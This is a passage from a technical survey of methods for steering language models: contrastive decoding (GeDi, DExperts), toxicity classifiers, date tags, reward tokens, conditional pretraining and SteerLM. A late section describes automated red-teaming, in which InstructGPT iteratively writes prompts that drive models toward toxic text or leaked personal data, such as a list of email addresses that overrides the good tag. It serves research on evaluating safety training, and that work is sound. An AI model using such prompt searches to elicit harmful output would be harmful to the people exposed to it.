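For "lovely", the probability of the positive code is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. Its square is 0.81, and 0.81 × 0.04 = 0.0324. The program does the same for the rest of the vocabulary and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

"Lovely" and "dreadful" were equally likely in the large model, but "lovely" is now 81 times as likely as "dreadful". If the guide wrote the text itself with the positive code, the ratio would be only 9. It would also write "cinematic" more than half as often as "lovely", because "cinematic" is common in both positive and negative film reviews. Contrasting two codes can steer more strongly than using one because whatever they share cancels out. Only the difference between them affects the large model, and ω can amplify that difference.

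The formula also steers more strongly when the earlier text fits the opposite code better than the wanted one. If "The evening was" were four times as likely under the negative code, p(c | x, v) would be 0.69 for "lovely" and 0.027 for "dreadful", so their ratio before squaring would be about 26 instead of 9. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust the calculation for text length and discard some of the tokens least likely to fit the wanted code.

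In a test of the method, people read continuations of book chapter openings of at least 150 characters and rated their tone from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). CTRL scored 2.86 when asked for positive text and 2.90 when asked for negative text, so its codes had no visible effect on tone. When the small guide model wrote the text itself, it scored 3.13 and 2.50, and raters thought more than half of its texts resembled film reviews. When the same model guided the largest version of GPT-2, the scores were 3.85 and 1.85, and only 2% of the positive texts and 16% of the negative ones resembled film reviews. The guided model had over four times as many parameters as the guide, which may explain part of the improvement in style.

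GeDi is much faster than PPLM because it scores the whole vocabulary with one pass per code through the small model. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.1 for PPLM.

### DExperts and the price of contrast

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the two codes with two separate small models. For toxicity, they fine-tuned an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. A language model gives each candidate token a raw score, z, before turning the scores into probabilities. DExperts changes the main model's score to

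z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z⁺ comes from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies p by (p⁺ / p⁻)^α. With the numbers from the GeDi example and α = 1, "lovely" gains a factor of 9 and "dreadful" loses one, which again makes a ratio of 81. Only tokens that the main model already considers fairly likely are eligible, so a large factor can't bring in an absurd word. Classifier-free guidance, which later work used with metadata tags, makes a similar subtraction inside a single model.

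Liu and colleagues compared the methods on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using a larger version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | Not reported |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.09 |
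| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 with the anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

The expert alone is the closest equivalent to a single tag, and it barely reduced toxicity. Most of the benefit came from subtracting the anti-expert. PPLM had almost no effect here, unlike in the test by Gehman and colleagues. Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt, used a larger GPT-2 and retrained PPLM's classifier. Any of these changes may have contributed to the difference.

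Contrast also made the text less fluent as measured by perplexity, especially with GeDi. But the perplexity was computed with an even larger GPT-2, so it rises whenever steering leads to words that are unlikely under that model. Krause and colleagues' human raters saw no loss of quality, giving GeDi's less toxic text 3.25 or 3.44 out of 4, depending on how the guide was trained, and unguided text 3.23. Krause and colleagues always chose the most likely token instead of sampling, which may have kept the text fluent.

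DExperts needed little training data. Its small models reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level after training on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text. The method also lowered a GPT-3 model's toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%, although Liu and colleagues could reach that model only through OpenAI's API, which returned probabilities for the top 100 tokens at each step.

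Liu and colleagues also tested whether each method could produce positive text from prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. CTRL, with the code for a five-star review, succeeded in 19% of cases and DExperts in 36%, compared with 62% and 94% on neutral prompts. The positive expert alone did best on the negative prompts, with 44%, but it tended to steer every text towards films.

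### The classifier as judge

Most of these tests used a classifier to measure success. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to choose the prompts, select the clean training text and score the results. In the sentiment test, the classifier that scored the output was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the DExperts models, which may have given those models an advantage. Liu and colleagues also checked their results with human raters, who preferred DExperts too.

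In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) examined how far Perspective's toxicity scores can be trusted. They tried to reduce the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering the training data, filtering the output, applying PPLM or combining these methods. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. On average, human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity.

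People and Perspective disagreed about the texts with the highest scores. After strong detoxification, people judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Much of this happens because toxic texts become rare. For example, if a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones, and 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 80 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones. If only 5 are toxic, it flags 4 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones. As a method removes more toxic text, a larger share of the remaining flags are mistakes, and further improvement in the score may mean only that the model avoids whatever triggers false flags.

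The mistakes were systematic. For the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering training data with such a classifier removes harmless text about the same people, so the model becomes worse at predicting it. The loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was almost identical before filtering, but higher for female actors afterwards. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

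*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that every detoxification technique it tested raised perplexity on non-toxic tweets. Part of the increase probably came from training on online comments but testing on tweets.

The objection should apply to any tag that a toxicity classifier assigns, though Welbl and colleagues did not test tags. If the classifier wrongly tags harmless texts about gay people as toxic, a model that follows the non-toxic tag will write about gay people less often. Human ratings are imperfect too. Welbl and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

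### Later models and tests

Developers have moved from GPT-2 and CTRL to much larger models fine-tuned to follow plain-language instructions, often with training on human preferences, so users can ask for a polite answer without a control code. The older steering methods do not always carry over to these newer models. *UniDetox* (2025) applied DExperts to three models with about 7 billion parameters and found that its effect varied from model to model.

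Newer tests also cover hate speech without slurs or swear words. Surana and colleagues ran DExperts on the smallest GPT-2 and found no toxic continuations for ordinary web prompts, but 1.5% were toxic for prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of politely worded statements about minorities. The true rate may be higher, because this test again used Perspective to measure toxicity, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective often misses implicit hate speech. Surana and colleagues cite work in which more recent safety classifiers, such as ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard, also often classified hateful metaphors as harmless.

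The original scores are also hard to compare with later ones, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering each version. Hartmann and colleagues recount that the number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts labelled toxic fell by 49% when other researchers rescored them with a later version. Jigsaw will shut the service down after 31 December 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study how it behaved.

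## Date tags and facts that change, 2021 to 2022

Most news articles come with a publication date, so a date tag does not depend on a classifier's judgement as a toxicity tag does. A date can change which answer is correct as well as how a text sounds. CTRL produced different leaders for different years when given made-up CNN web addresses, but the year was only one part of a longer tag. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested the date alone and measured how many facts the model got right.

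### Averaging, forgetting and overconfidence

Dhingra and colleagues, a team at Google, described three problems with models trained on undated text from many years.

They call the first one averaging. The training text may describe the basketball player LeBron James as a Cavaliers player in one place and a Lakers player in another. A model without dates must split its probability between the two answers, as it does with text from several sources. Suppose a model trains on equal amounts of news from each year between 2010 and 2018, and the news always names the sitting British prime minister. Gordon Brown held the office for about 4 of those 108 months, David Cameron for 74 and Theresa May for 30. The best prediction without a date is then 4% for Brown, 69% for Cameron and 27% for May, whichever year the question is about. Asked about 2017, when May was in office, the model would answer "Cameron".

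Forgetting, in their sense, happens because the web has less old text than recent text. A model may therefore never memorise facts that were true only in years with little text.

The remaining problem is poor temporal calibration, or overconfidence about the future. People use a model for years after its training data end. A model could reasonably stay confident about the capital of Alaska for the next twenty years, but not about the governor.

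### The date prefix and its two rivals

To handle facts that change, Dhingra and colleagues put a short piece of plain text, such as "year: 2014", in front of each input to T5, an encoder–decoder model that reads a sentence with a gap and writes the missing words. If x is the sentence with the gap, y the missing words and t the year, training maximises p(y | t, x) instead of p(y | x). T5 isn't trained to predict its input, so the prefix needs no loss masking.

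The training data, called CustomNews, contain a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2020. Dhingra and colleagues split the articles into sentences and hid a name or a date in each, because filling such a gap usually takes factual knowledge. They trained only on 2010 to 2018, with equal amounts from every year to reduce forgetting, and kept 2019 and 2020 for testing. They compared three set-ups, each starting from a public version of T5 and training for another 300,000 steps:

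- Uniform is a single model trained on all nine years without dates.
- Yearly consists of nine separate models, one per year. Each question goes to the model for its year, and questions about 2019 or 2020 go to the 2018 model.
- Temporal is a single model trained on all nine years with the date prefix.

The TempLAMA dataset tests knowledge of changing facts. It was built from Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its facts began and ended, and it covers nine relations, such as a person's employer, party or sports team. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should be completed with Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The dataset has 50,310 queries, one for each year in which a fact held. A few went into the training data to teach the models the expected form of an answer, but the test queries were about other people and organisations.

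The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For example, "Real Madrid" scores 80 if the correct answer is "Real Madrid CF", because both of its words are right, but it lacks one of the correct answer's three. The table gives results for the 737-million-parameter version of T5. The first row is a T5 with extra training on Wikipedia and TempLAMA queries, but not on the news.

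| Set-up | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news training | 15.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 17.3 |
| Uniform | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| Yearly | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Temporal | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |

The prefix added 1.6 points on TempLAMA, far less than the 9.3-point difference between the first two rows. A date can help only if the model has memorised the right answer, and scores below 30 suggest that it often had not. On another set of time-dependent questions, the prefix raised the share of exactly correct answers from 4.7% to 5.1%.

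The mistakes that the prefix did correct look like averaging over the whole period. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, Uniform answered Theresa May and Temporal answered David Cameron. For the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, Uniform gave Janet Yellen and Temporal gave her successor, Jerome Powell. According to Dhingra and colleagues, Uniform often gave whoever was more prominent in the news across the period. The answer of Theresa May might also have another cause, since the public T5 had learned from web text collected in April 2019, when she was prime minister.

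Yearly did best on news from the training years, which is full of short-lived events, but it needed nine times the parameters and computing. *TiMoE*, a 2025 paper on a time-aware mixture of language experts, returned to the idea, using a router to combine separate GPT-2 models for different periods. The combined model did slightly worse than an ordinary GPT-2 on eight standard tests.

The single-year models beat Uniform on answers that stayed correct for less than five years, but Uniform did better on answers that lasted longer. A single-year model's training data contains no conflicting answers from other years, but it also lacks those years' mentions of lasting facts. Temporal fell between the two on both kinds of fact, which gave it the best average.

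On TempLAMA, the prefix didn't help the smallest T5, which has 110 million parameters (20.5 with it and 20.7 without), but it raised the score of the 11-billion-parameter model from 28.4 to 30.5. A larger model probably has more room to store a separate answer for each period. Dhingra and colleagues similarly suggest that a longer period calls for a larger model, but their evidence is weak. When they trained on news from 2004 to 2018, Temporal still beat Uniform, and its lead on news from 2010 to 2018 shrank by only 0.2 points, from 1.5 to 1.3.

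Publication dates are also an imperfect label for facts, since a 2016 article about the 2008 financial crisis gets the tag 2016. Only 3.9% of the sentences in CustomNews name a year from 2010 to 2018, so for nearly all the others the prefix is the only date, and it is approximate. Dhingra and colleagues did not try periods shorter or longer than a year, although a year is too coarse for some facts. Britain, for example, had two prime ministers in 2016.

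### Confidence about later years

Temporal had a perplexity of 13.6 on news from 2019 and 2020, compared with 14.4 for Uniform and 23.3 for Yearly. On the training years, their perplexities were 11.3, 11.7 and 13.6, respectively. Each Yearly model trained on only a ninth of the data, and the 2018 model was used for both 2019 and 2020.

Single-year models did worse the further the test year was from the training year in either direction, but the drop was larger when the test year came later. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for several of the web collections used to train recent models. One likely reason is that people keep writing about past events, so later text contains much of what a model needs for earlier years.

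None of the models, including Temporal with its date prefix, predicted the TempLAMA facts that changed after the training period. Temporal scored better for 2019 and 2020 because it carried the latest answer forward for facts that had stayed the same. The public T5 had already seen web text up to April 2019, so the test period was not entirely unseen.

Dhingra and colleagues then tested whether the models' confidence fell at the right rate. They took the questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018, moved the year forward in steps from 2019 to 2029 and recorded the probability of the 2018 answer. This probability fell for every model, and with Temporal it fell clearly faster for questions whose answer had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for questions with only one answer in that period.

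Another test used 86 questions about where something would be in a future year, with either the 200 largest US cities or 249 countries as possible answers. Some of the locations change often (the NBA All-Star Game), some rarely (an athlete's team) and some never (the Space Needle in Seattle). The test measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 5.3 if it gives all 200 cities equal probability.

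The T5 without news training had low entropy for all three kinds of question in all years, so it was confident even where it had no basis to be. Uniform and Temporal were both least certain about the locations that change most often. Temporal's entropy for locations that rarely or never change stayed almost flat until 2022 and then began to rise, even for landmarks. The prefix seems to have given sensible results for about four years past the training data. But the researchers picked the 86 questions themselves, and entropy also depends on how many plausible answers each question has.

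### Updating a model with new text

Dhingra and colleagues found that models lost older facts when training continued on 2019 news alone, so they mixed in news from 2010 to 2018 in varying proportions. The Uniform model improved on 2019 but got worse on the earlier years whatever the proportions. The Temporal model lost very little on the earlier years as long as no more than 60% of the examples came from 2019. With an even split, after 10,000 further steps it matched a Temporal model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps on news from 2010 to 2019.

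The prefix probably helps because it lets the model store a separate answer for each year. The prefixes "year: 2012" and "year: 2019" make two different inputs, so the model can link Ronaldo to Real Madrid in one and to Juventus in the other. Without a prefix the input is the same in both years, and learning that he plays for Juventus means lowering the probability of Real Madrid.

More recent models can absorb new text without date tags. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on web pages collected after the models' original data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. No model's average score on thirteen general tests changed by more than 0.01.

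About 60% to 70% of the web addresses in Öncel and colleagues' new collections had appeared in earlier ones, so the models were in effect training on a mixture of old and new material. This may explain why the results differed from those of Dhingra and colleagues, who saw a loss with 2019 news alone. Some losses are also not visible in the averages. On true-or-false questions about earlier news, the model that improved most, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Öncel and colleagues did not train a version with date tags, so it is unknown whether tags would have prevented some of these losses.

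### Other ways to supply a date

Several groups built dates into BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2021), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, put a special token such as <2021> before each sentence and sometimes hid that token too. Their model, TempoBERT, therefore learned both to infer the date from the text and to use the date when filling in other hidden tokens. They mainly wanted to find words whose meaning had changed, such as "awful", which once meant marvellous. For 97 words from a forum of Liverpool football fans, TempoBERT's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the fans' own ratings, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. TempoBERT's correlation was only 0.20 to 0.26 when training never hid the date.

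TempoBERT could also date sentences from the *New York Times*, though not well. It predicted the right decade for 53% of them and the right year, out of 40, for 9%. A single sentence usually contains few clues to its year, and a date tag helps most when such clues are scarce.

Wang, Jatowt and colleagues (2023) trained BiTimeBERT to fill in hidden time expressions such as "last December" and to predict the month in which each article appeared. After fine-tuning, it named the right year for 59% of *New York Times* articles, compared with 39% for a BERT with ordinary training on the same newspaper. This makes it useful for dating documents and events, but it takes no date tag, so users cannot steer it with a date.

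Another option is to build the date into the network itself. In a Transformer, how much one token draws on another depends on the product of two vectors, called a query and a key. In *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, Rosin and Radinsky (2022) inserted a matrix computed from the date between the two, so that the date rescales the link between every pair of words. A date token only adds one more item for the words to draw on. On a test of changes in word meaning, the new method's correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for English and 0.76 for German, compared with 0.47 and 0.58 for date tokens. Using both together gave 0.55 for English but only 0.68 for German. The test had 37 English words and 48 German ones, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

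Cao and Wang (2022), in *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation*, compared dates written in words with dates encoded as vectors. The text version put a sentence such as "Today is 18 January 2015." before the input. The vector version multiplied learned vectors by the numbers for the year, month and day. Vectors gave the best overall scores for writing biographies from tables of facts, while text prompts did better for summarizing news and continuing Wikipedia passages.

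Cao and Wang then changed the dates and compared the outputs. With date vectors, the text hardly changed, and the changes had nothing to do with time, so the higher scores for biographies probably did not come from knowing the date. With textual dates, the model responded to the change. It correctly summarised an article from February 2017 as reporting a loss "for the three months to December", and switched to "the second quarter" when the date moved to August. It still made mistakes that knowledge of the world would have prevented, such as writing about the first three months of the year when given a date of 9 March, before those months were over.

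Vectors can work if the task forces the model to use them. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) gave a model the number of seconds since some event as a vector and had it choose an action, such as whether to refresh stored data. The model chose correctly 93% of the time, but 33% when the researchers shuffled the numbers. With a timestamp written in the prompt instead, it chose correctly 99% of the time.

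### Dates in current models

Many chat models now also receive the date as text. The chat templates for several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, insert a date before the user's first message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) points out that Llama 3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the operator supplies another date. None of the 16 research papers it checked stated which date was in their prompts. These dates indicate the current day to the model, whereas the prefix for T5 also labelled every training example.

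Users can also put a year in the question itself, but models may ignore it. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. When they deleted the year from questions that six models had answered correctly, the models still got 51% to 61% of them right. Some of these questions have the same answer whatever the year, but for others the models were probably giving the most familiar name.

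Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether 18 models assign a fact a higher probability with a right date than with a wrong one. The best five did so in 72% to 83% of comparisons. But the most reliable model got every comparison right for only 6% of the 2,003 facts, a strict standard because each fact had about 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones.

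When a model does use the year, it appears to make both a general adjustment and one specific to the person in the question. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TempLAMA questions that the models answered correctly, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They ran each question with two different years and copied the model's internal state at the end of the person's name from the first run into the second. The prediction shifted towards the answer for the first run's year, while the answers for other years hardly moved. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other people, produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the year had mostly changed how the model represented that particular person.

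The model also uses the year directly at the last word of the question, and its upper layers turn this into a preference for one answer. The effects of this direct path and the path through the name are roughly additive. The path through the name contributed 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political and other offices, but 20% to 46% for sports teams. That path exists only if the year comes before the name, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. This may be why the models tested by Wallat and colleagues did 1% to 5% better when the year came at the start of the question instead of the end.

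## Tags for reward and human preference, 2021 to 2023

A tag can rate a text's quality as well as give its date or source, so users can ask for text with the highest rating. Gehman and colleagues had tried this with toxicity tags and found little effect. More effective versions drew on reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions, such as moves in a game, and learns from the numerical rewards that follow.

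### Decision Transformer and the wanted return

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, then favour the actions with the highest estimates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used sequence prediction instead. They took records of past play, both good and bad, and trained a Transformer on sequences of the form

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

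Here s is the state of the game, a is the player's action, and R is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the record. The return-to-go works as a tag. It is unknown during play but easy to compute afterwards.

The model learns to predict each action from everything before it, including the return. To use the model, someone sets R₁ to the total reward they want, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. A request for 90 becomes 70 once the player has earned 20. Unlike a control code, which usually stays the same for a whole text, this tag can change at every step.

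In one example, the player must find the shortest path through a network of points and loses 1 at every step until it reaches the goal. The training records were random walks, most of them presumably inefficient, but some took a good route from a given point, and their tags reflected this. When the tag at each point was set to the highest likely return, the model combined these good steps into shortest paths.

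On every task where Chen and colleagues varied the requested return, it correlated strongly with the return the model achieved. They also found that on simulated robots, for which they had plenty of data, Decision Transformer did no more than imitate its best examples. It averaged about 56, where 100 is an expert's score, and so did a model trained only on the best 10% of the records. A model that imitated all the records without tags averaged 40.

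The result was very different on Atari games, where the experiments used only 1% of the available data. In Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, Decision Transformer scored 268, the untagged model 139, and the model trained on the best 10% of the data only 29. The bad records evidently contained useful information about the game, which the tags let the model learn without copying the bad play.

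### Quark and repeated tagging

Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of records. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had a language model produce new examples as training went on. They started with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and repeated three steps:

1. The model continues each of 85,000 prompts, and a classifier scores the results. They join a pool with the texts from earlier rounds.
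2. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five equal bins, each with its own reward token.
3. The model trains on texts from all five bins, with the matching token before each prompt.

From the second round on, the model writes its new examples with the token for the best bin in front, and users do the same after training. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and r the reward token, training maximises

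log p(y | x, r) − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original GPT-2, and β sets the size of this penalty.

Two features may explain why Quark did much better than the toxicity tags of Gehman and colleagues. Their non-toxic tag probably covered nearly all the documents, while each of Quark's tokens covers a fifth of the pool. Quark also sorts the pool again in every round, so the text marked with the best token keeps improving.

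On the non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Quark's toxicity probability was 3.5%, compared with 52.0% for GPT-2, 12.8% for DExperts and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Given negative prompts, Quark produced positive text 47% of the time, compared with 36% for DExperts and 19% for CTRL.

Quark's output had a perplexity of 12.5, close to the 11.3 that Lu and colleagues list for GPT-2. They took the perplexities of the older steering methods from the DExperts paper, which lists 25.5 for GPT-2, so those figures are probably not comparable with Quark's.

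The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which had also supplied the rewards in training. Human raters saw smaller differences. They found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied, with each rated less toxic in 12% of pairs.

Lu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on a separate set of prompts. The full version again had a toxicity probability of 3.5%. This rose to 18.3% when all the examples came from the original GPT-2, so the new examples in each round were important. Training only on the best bin, with its token, lowered toxicity probability to 1.4% but made the output less varied and less fluent. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the texts in that bin.

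### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Quark corrects a model that has already learned to write offensive text. Korbak and colleagues instead graded the text from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and put a good or bad token before each sentence, or before each line of code. Training on text tagged by a score and then sampling with the wanted tag is called conditional training. They tested it on three tasks:

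- Offensive language: a classifier estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic.
- Personal data: a detector counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
- Code style: a checker counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python.

For personal data and code style, a single violation made a sentence or line bad. The models for the first two tasks trained on a broad mixture of text, and the code style models trained on Python files from GitHub.

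Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining, which ignores the scores, and with four other ways of using them:

- Filtering removes documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences.
- Reward-weighted regression keeps every sentence but gives the better ones more weight in the loss.
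- Advantage-weighted regression sets the weight by how far the score exceeds the model's own forecast of it.

Each model generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt. Their average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. It was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further. As in the earlier toxicity tests, the classifier that scored the output was also used in training.

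The tags had little effect on general language skills. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-data model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for ordinary pretraining in both cases. Conditional training reduced diversity by narrowing the range of words used across texts, although repetition within each text increased only slightly. Filtering had a similar but weaker effect.

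The main exception was code, where filtering led to fewer style violations than conditional training. On HumanEval, a test of whether generated programs work, ordinary pretraining did better than conditional training. Only filtering caught up with ordinary pretraining, and it did so when the models had 100 attempts per problem. One possible reason is that nearly every line followed a tag in training, but in this test Korbak and colleagues put one "good" tag at the start and prevented the models from generating either tag after that. A line's style can also depend on the lines before it, which makes a separate grade for each line less meaningful.

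### Why keep the bad text?

Filtering out bad text, which seems simpler than tagging it, achieved the best or second-best score for unwanted content on every task. But it reduced general ability more than any other method on personal data and code style, as measured by how far the model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model.

Filtering removes a whole document when its average score is poor, including any good sentences and facts in it. Conditional training keeps the document and tags its sentences as good or bad. The model also learns grammar, vocabulary and facts from the bad sentences, and it can use them under the good tag because it has the same parameters for both tags. This matters most when data are scarce, as in the Atari experiments. When enough good data remain, filtering may do just as well.

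Tagged training data also include good sentences that follow bad ones, such as a calm reply to an insult. A model trained on filtered data sees fewer of these, so it may be less prepared for a user who writes something offensive. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. They also filtered whole documents but tagged individual sentences, so part of the advantage of tags may come from the finer labels.

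### Tags from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also took models partway through ordinary pretraining and added tags for the rest. For personal data, the score was the average number of detected items per character. It was 0.0013 (about one item in 770 characters) with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 with tags for the last 330 million. The paper's text gives the last amount as 3.3 billion, evidently a misprint.

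Even 330 million tokens is a tenth of the training, far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, so the comparison was favorable to late tagging in this respect. But the initial disruption from adding new tokens would have lasted for nearly a third of the shorter run. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left out the results because they were not competitive. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether tagged pretraining is better than well-tuned reinforcement learning.

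### Ten rounds of red-teaming

A model that gets low scores without a prompt may still respond badly when someone tries to provoke it, so Korbak and colleagues tested their models by red-teaming, or searching for prompts that cause bad behavior. They used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to write the prompts.

The search began with a pool of prompts. The target model continued each one 512 times, and the average score of the continuations measured how well the prompt worked. The program then drew four prompts, favouring the most successful, and InstructGPT used them as examples to write 20 new ones. Each search ran for ten rounds, and Korbak and colleagues ran ten searches for each model and task. The tagged model always received the good token before the prompt.

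After ten rounds, the tagged model's average score for toxicity and personal data was still up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. Tagging from the start also helped against the search. On personal data, the fully tagged model's score took ten rounds to reach the level that a model with late tags reached after one. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method against toxicity, but the least robust for personal data.

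However, the average score kept rising for every method, with no clear plateau by the tenth round, so a longer search would probably have found even worse prompts.

The most successful prompts show that context can override the tag. The worst insults led the ordinary model to write continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96, while the worst prompt for the tagged model led to an average of 0.16. But a list of five email addresses led the tagged model to produce 0.058 items of personal data per character, or about one every 17 characters, compared with 0.036 for the worst prompt listed for the ordinary model, "Twitter:". The good tag made personal data rare in general, but a list of addresses is strong evidence that another address comes next.

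Google used control tokens in pretraining PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google added them to only a fraction of the data and still obtained good results for toxicity. This suggests that a developer need not grade the whole corpus, which would reduce the work involved.

### SteerLM and several grades at once

By 2023, the usual way to fit a chat model to human preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes answers with a high predicted reward more likely. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that this too can be seen as conditioning a language model on evidence about what people prefer. The two methods aim for similar distributions:

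With a good tag: p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

With RLHF: p_new(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Here r(x) is the reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Both methods multiply the original probability of a text by a factor that depends on its quality. The tag's factor can't exceed 1, so all texts that are certainly good get the same factor, whereas the RLHF factor keeps growing with the reward. RLHF also fixes the preference during training, while a tag lets users choose it.

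In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented a model built at NVIDIA that lets users set seven attributes in plain text, each with a value from 0 to 9. A typical string begins "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9" and continues with creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness. A game developer could ask for a rude character without training a new model.

Training has four steps. A first model learns to predict the attribute values from 48,800 conversations with human ratings. It then labels a larger collection, including 348,600 conversations that had no such ratings. A second model learns to write each answer given the prompt and the attribute values. Finally, the second model writes new answers with quality set to 9, the first model grades them, and the second model trains again on the graded answers.

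In this last step, Dong and colleagues tag each answer with the grade it received, not the grade they requested. If they request a 9 and the model produces a 5, the answer becomes a correct example of a 5. Quark also sorts its samples by the scores they receive.

On 80 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM a total score 4.2% higher than ChatGPT 3.5's, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF a total 5.8% lower. This is weak evidence that the tags helped, because the models also differed in size, pretraining and data. The scores also don't measure how closely an answer matches a requested attribute level, such as humour at level 6.

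The follow-up *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges that the original method does not explicitly enforce the requested values. Its SteerLM 2.0 samples several answers to each prompt, uses the attribute model to estimate how well each matches those values, and trains the language model to favour the closer matches. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, although both its labelling and its training differed from the original.

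### Lucky outcomes

A return tag records the outcome that followed an action, and that outcome may have depended on luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a model asked for a high return will therefore copy lucky choices along with good ones.

Their example can be reduced to two lotteries. Lottery A always pays 1. Lottery B pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. Suppose the training data contain 100 plays of each. A return of 1 then appears in 150 records, 100 from A and 50 from B. A model asked for a return of 1 matches these proportions and chooses B a third of the time. Its average return is

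2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

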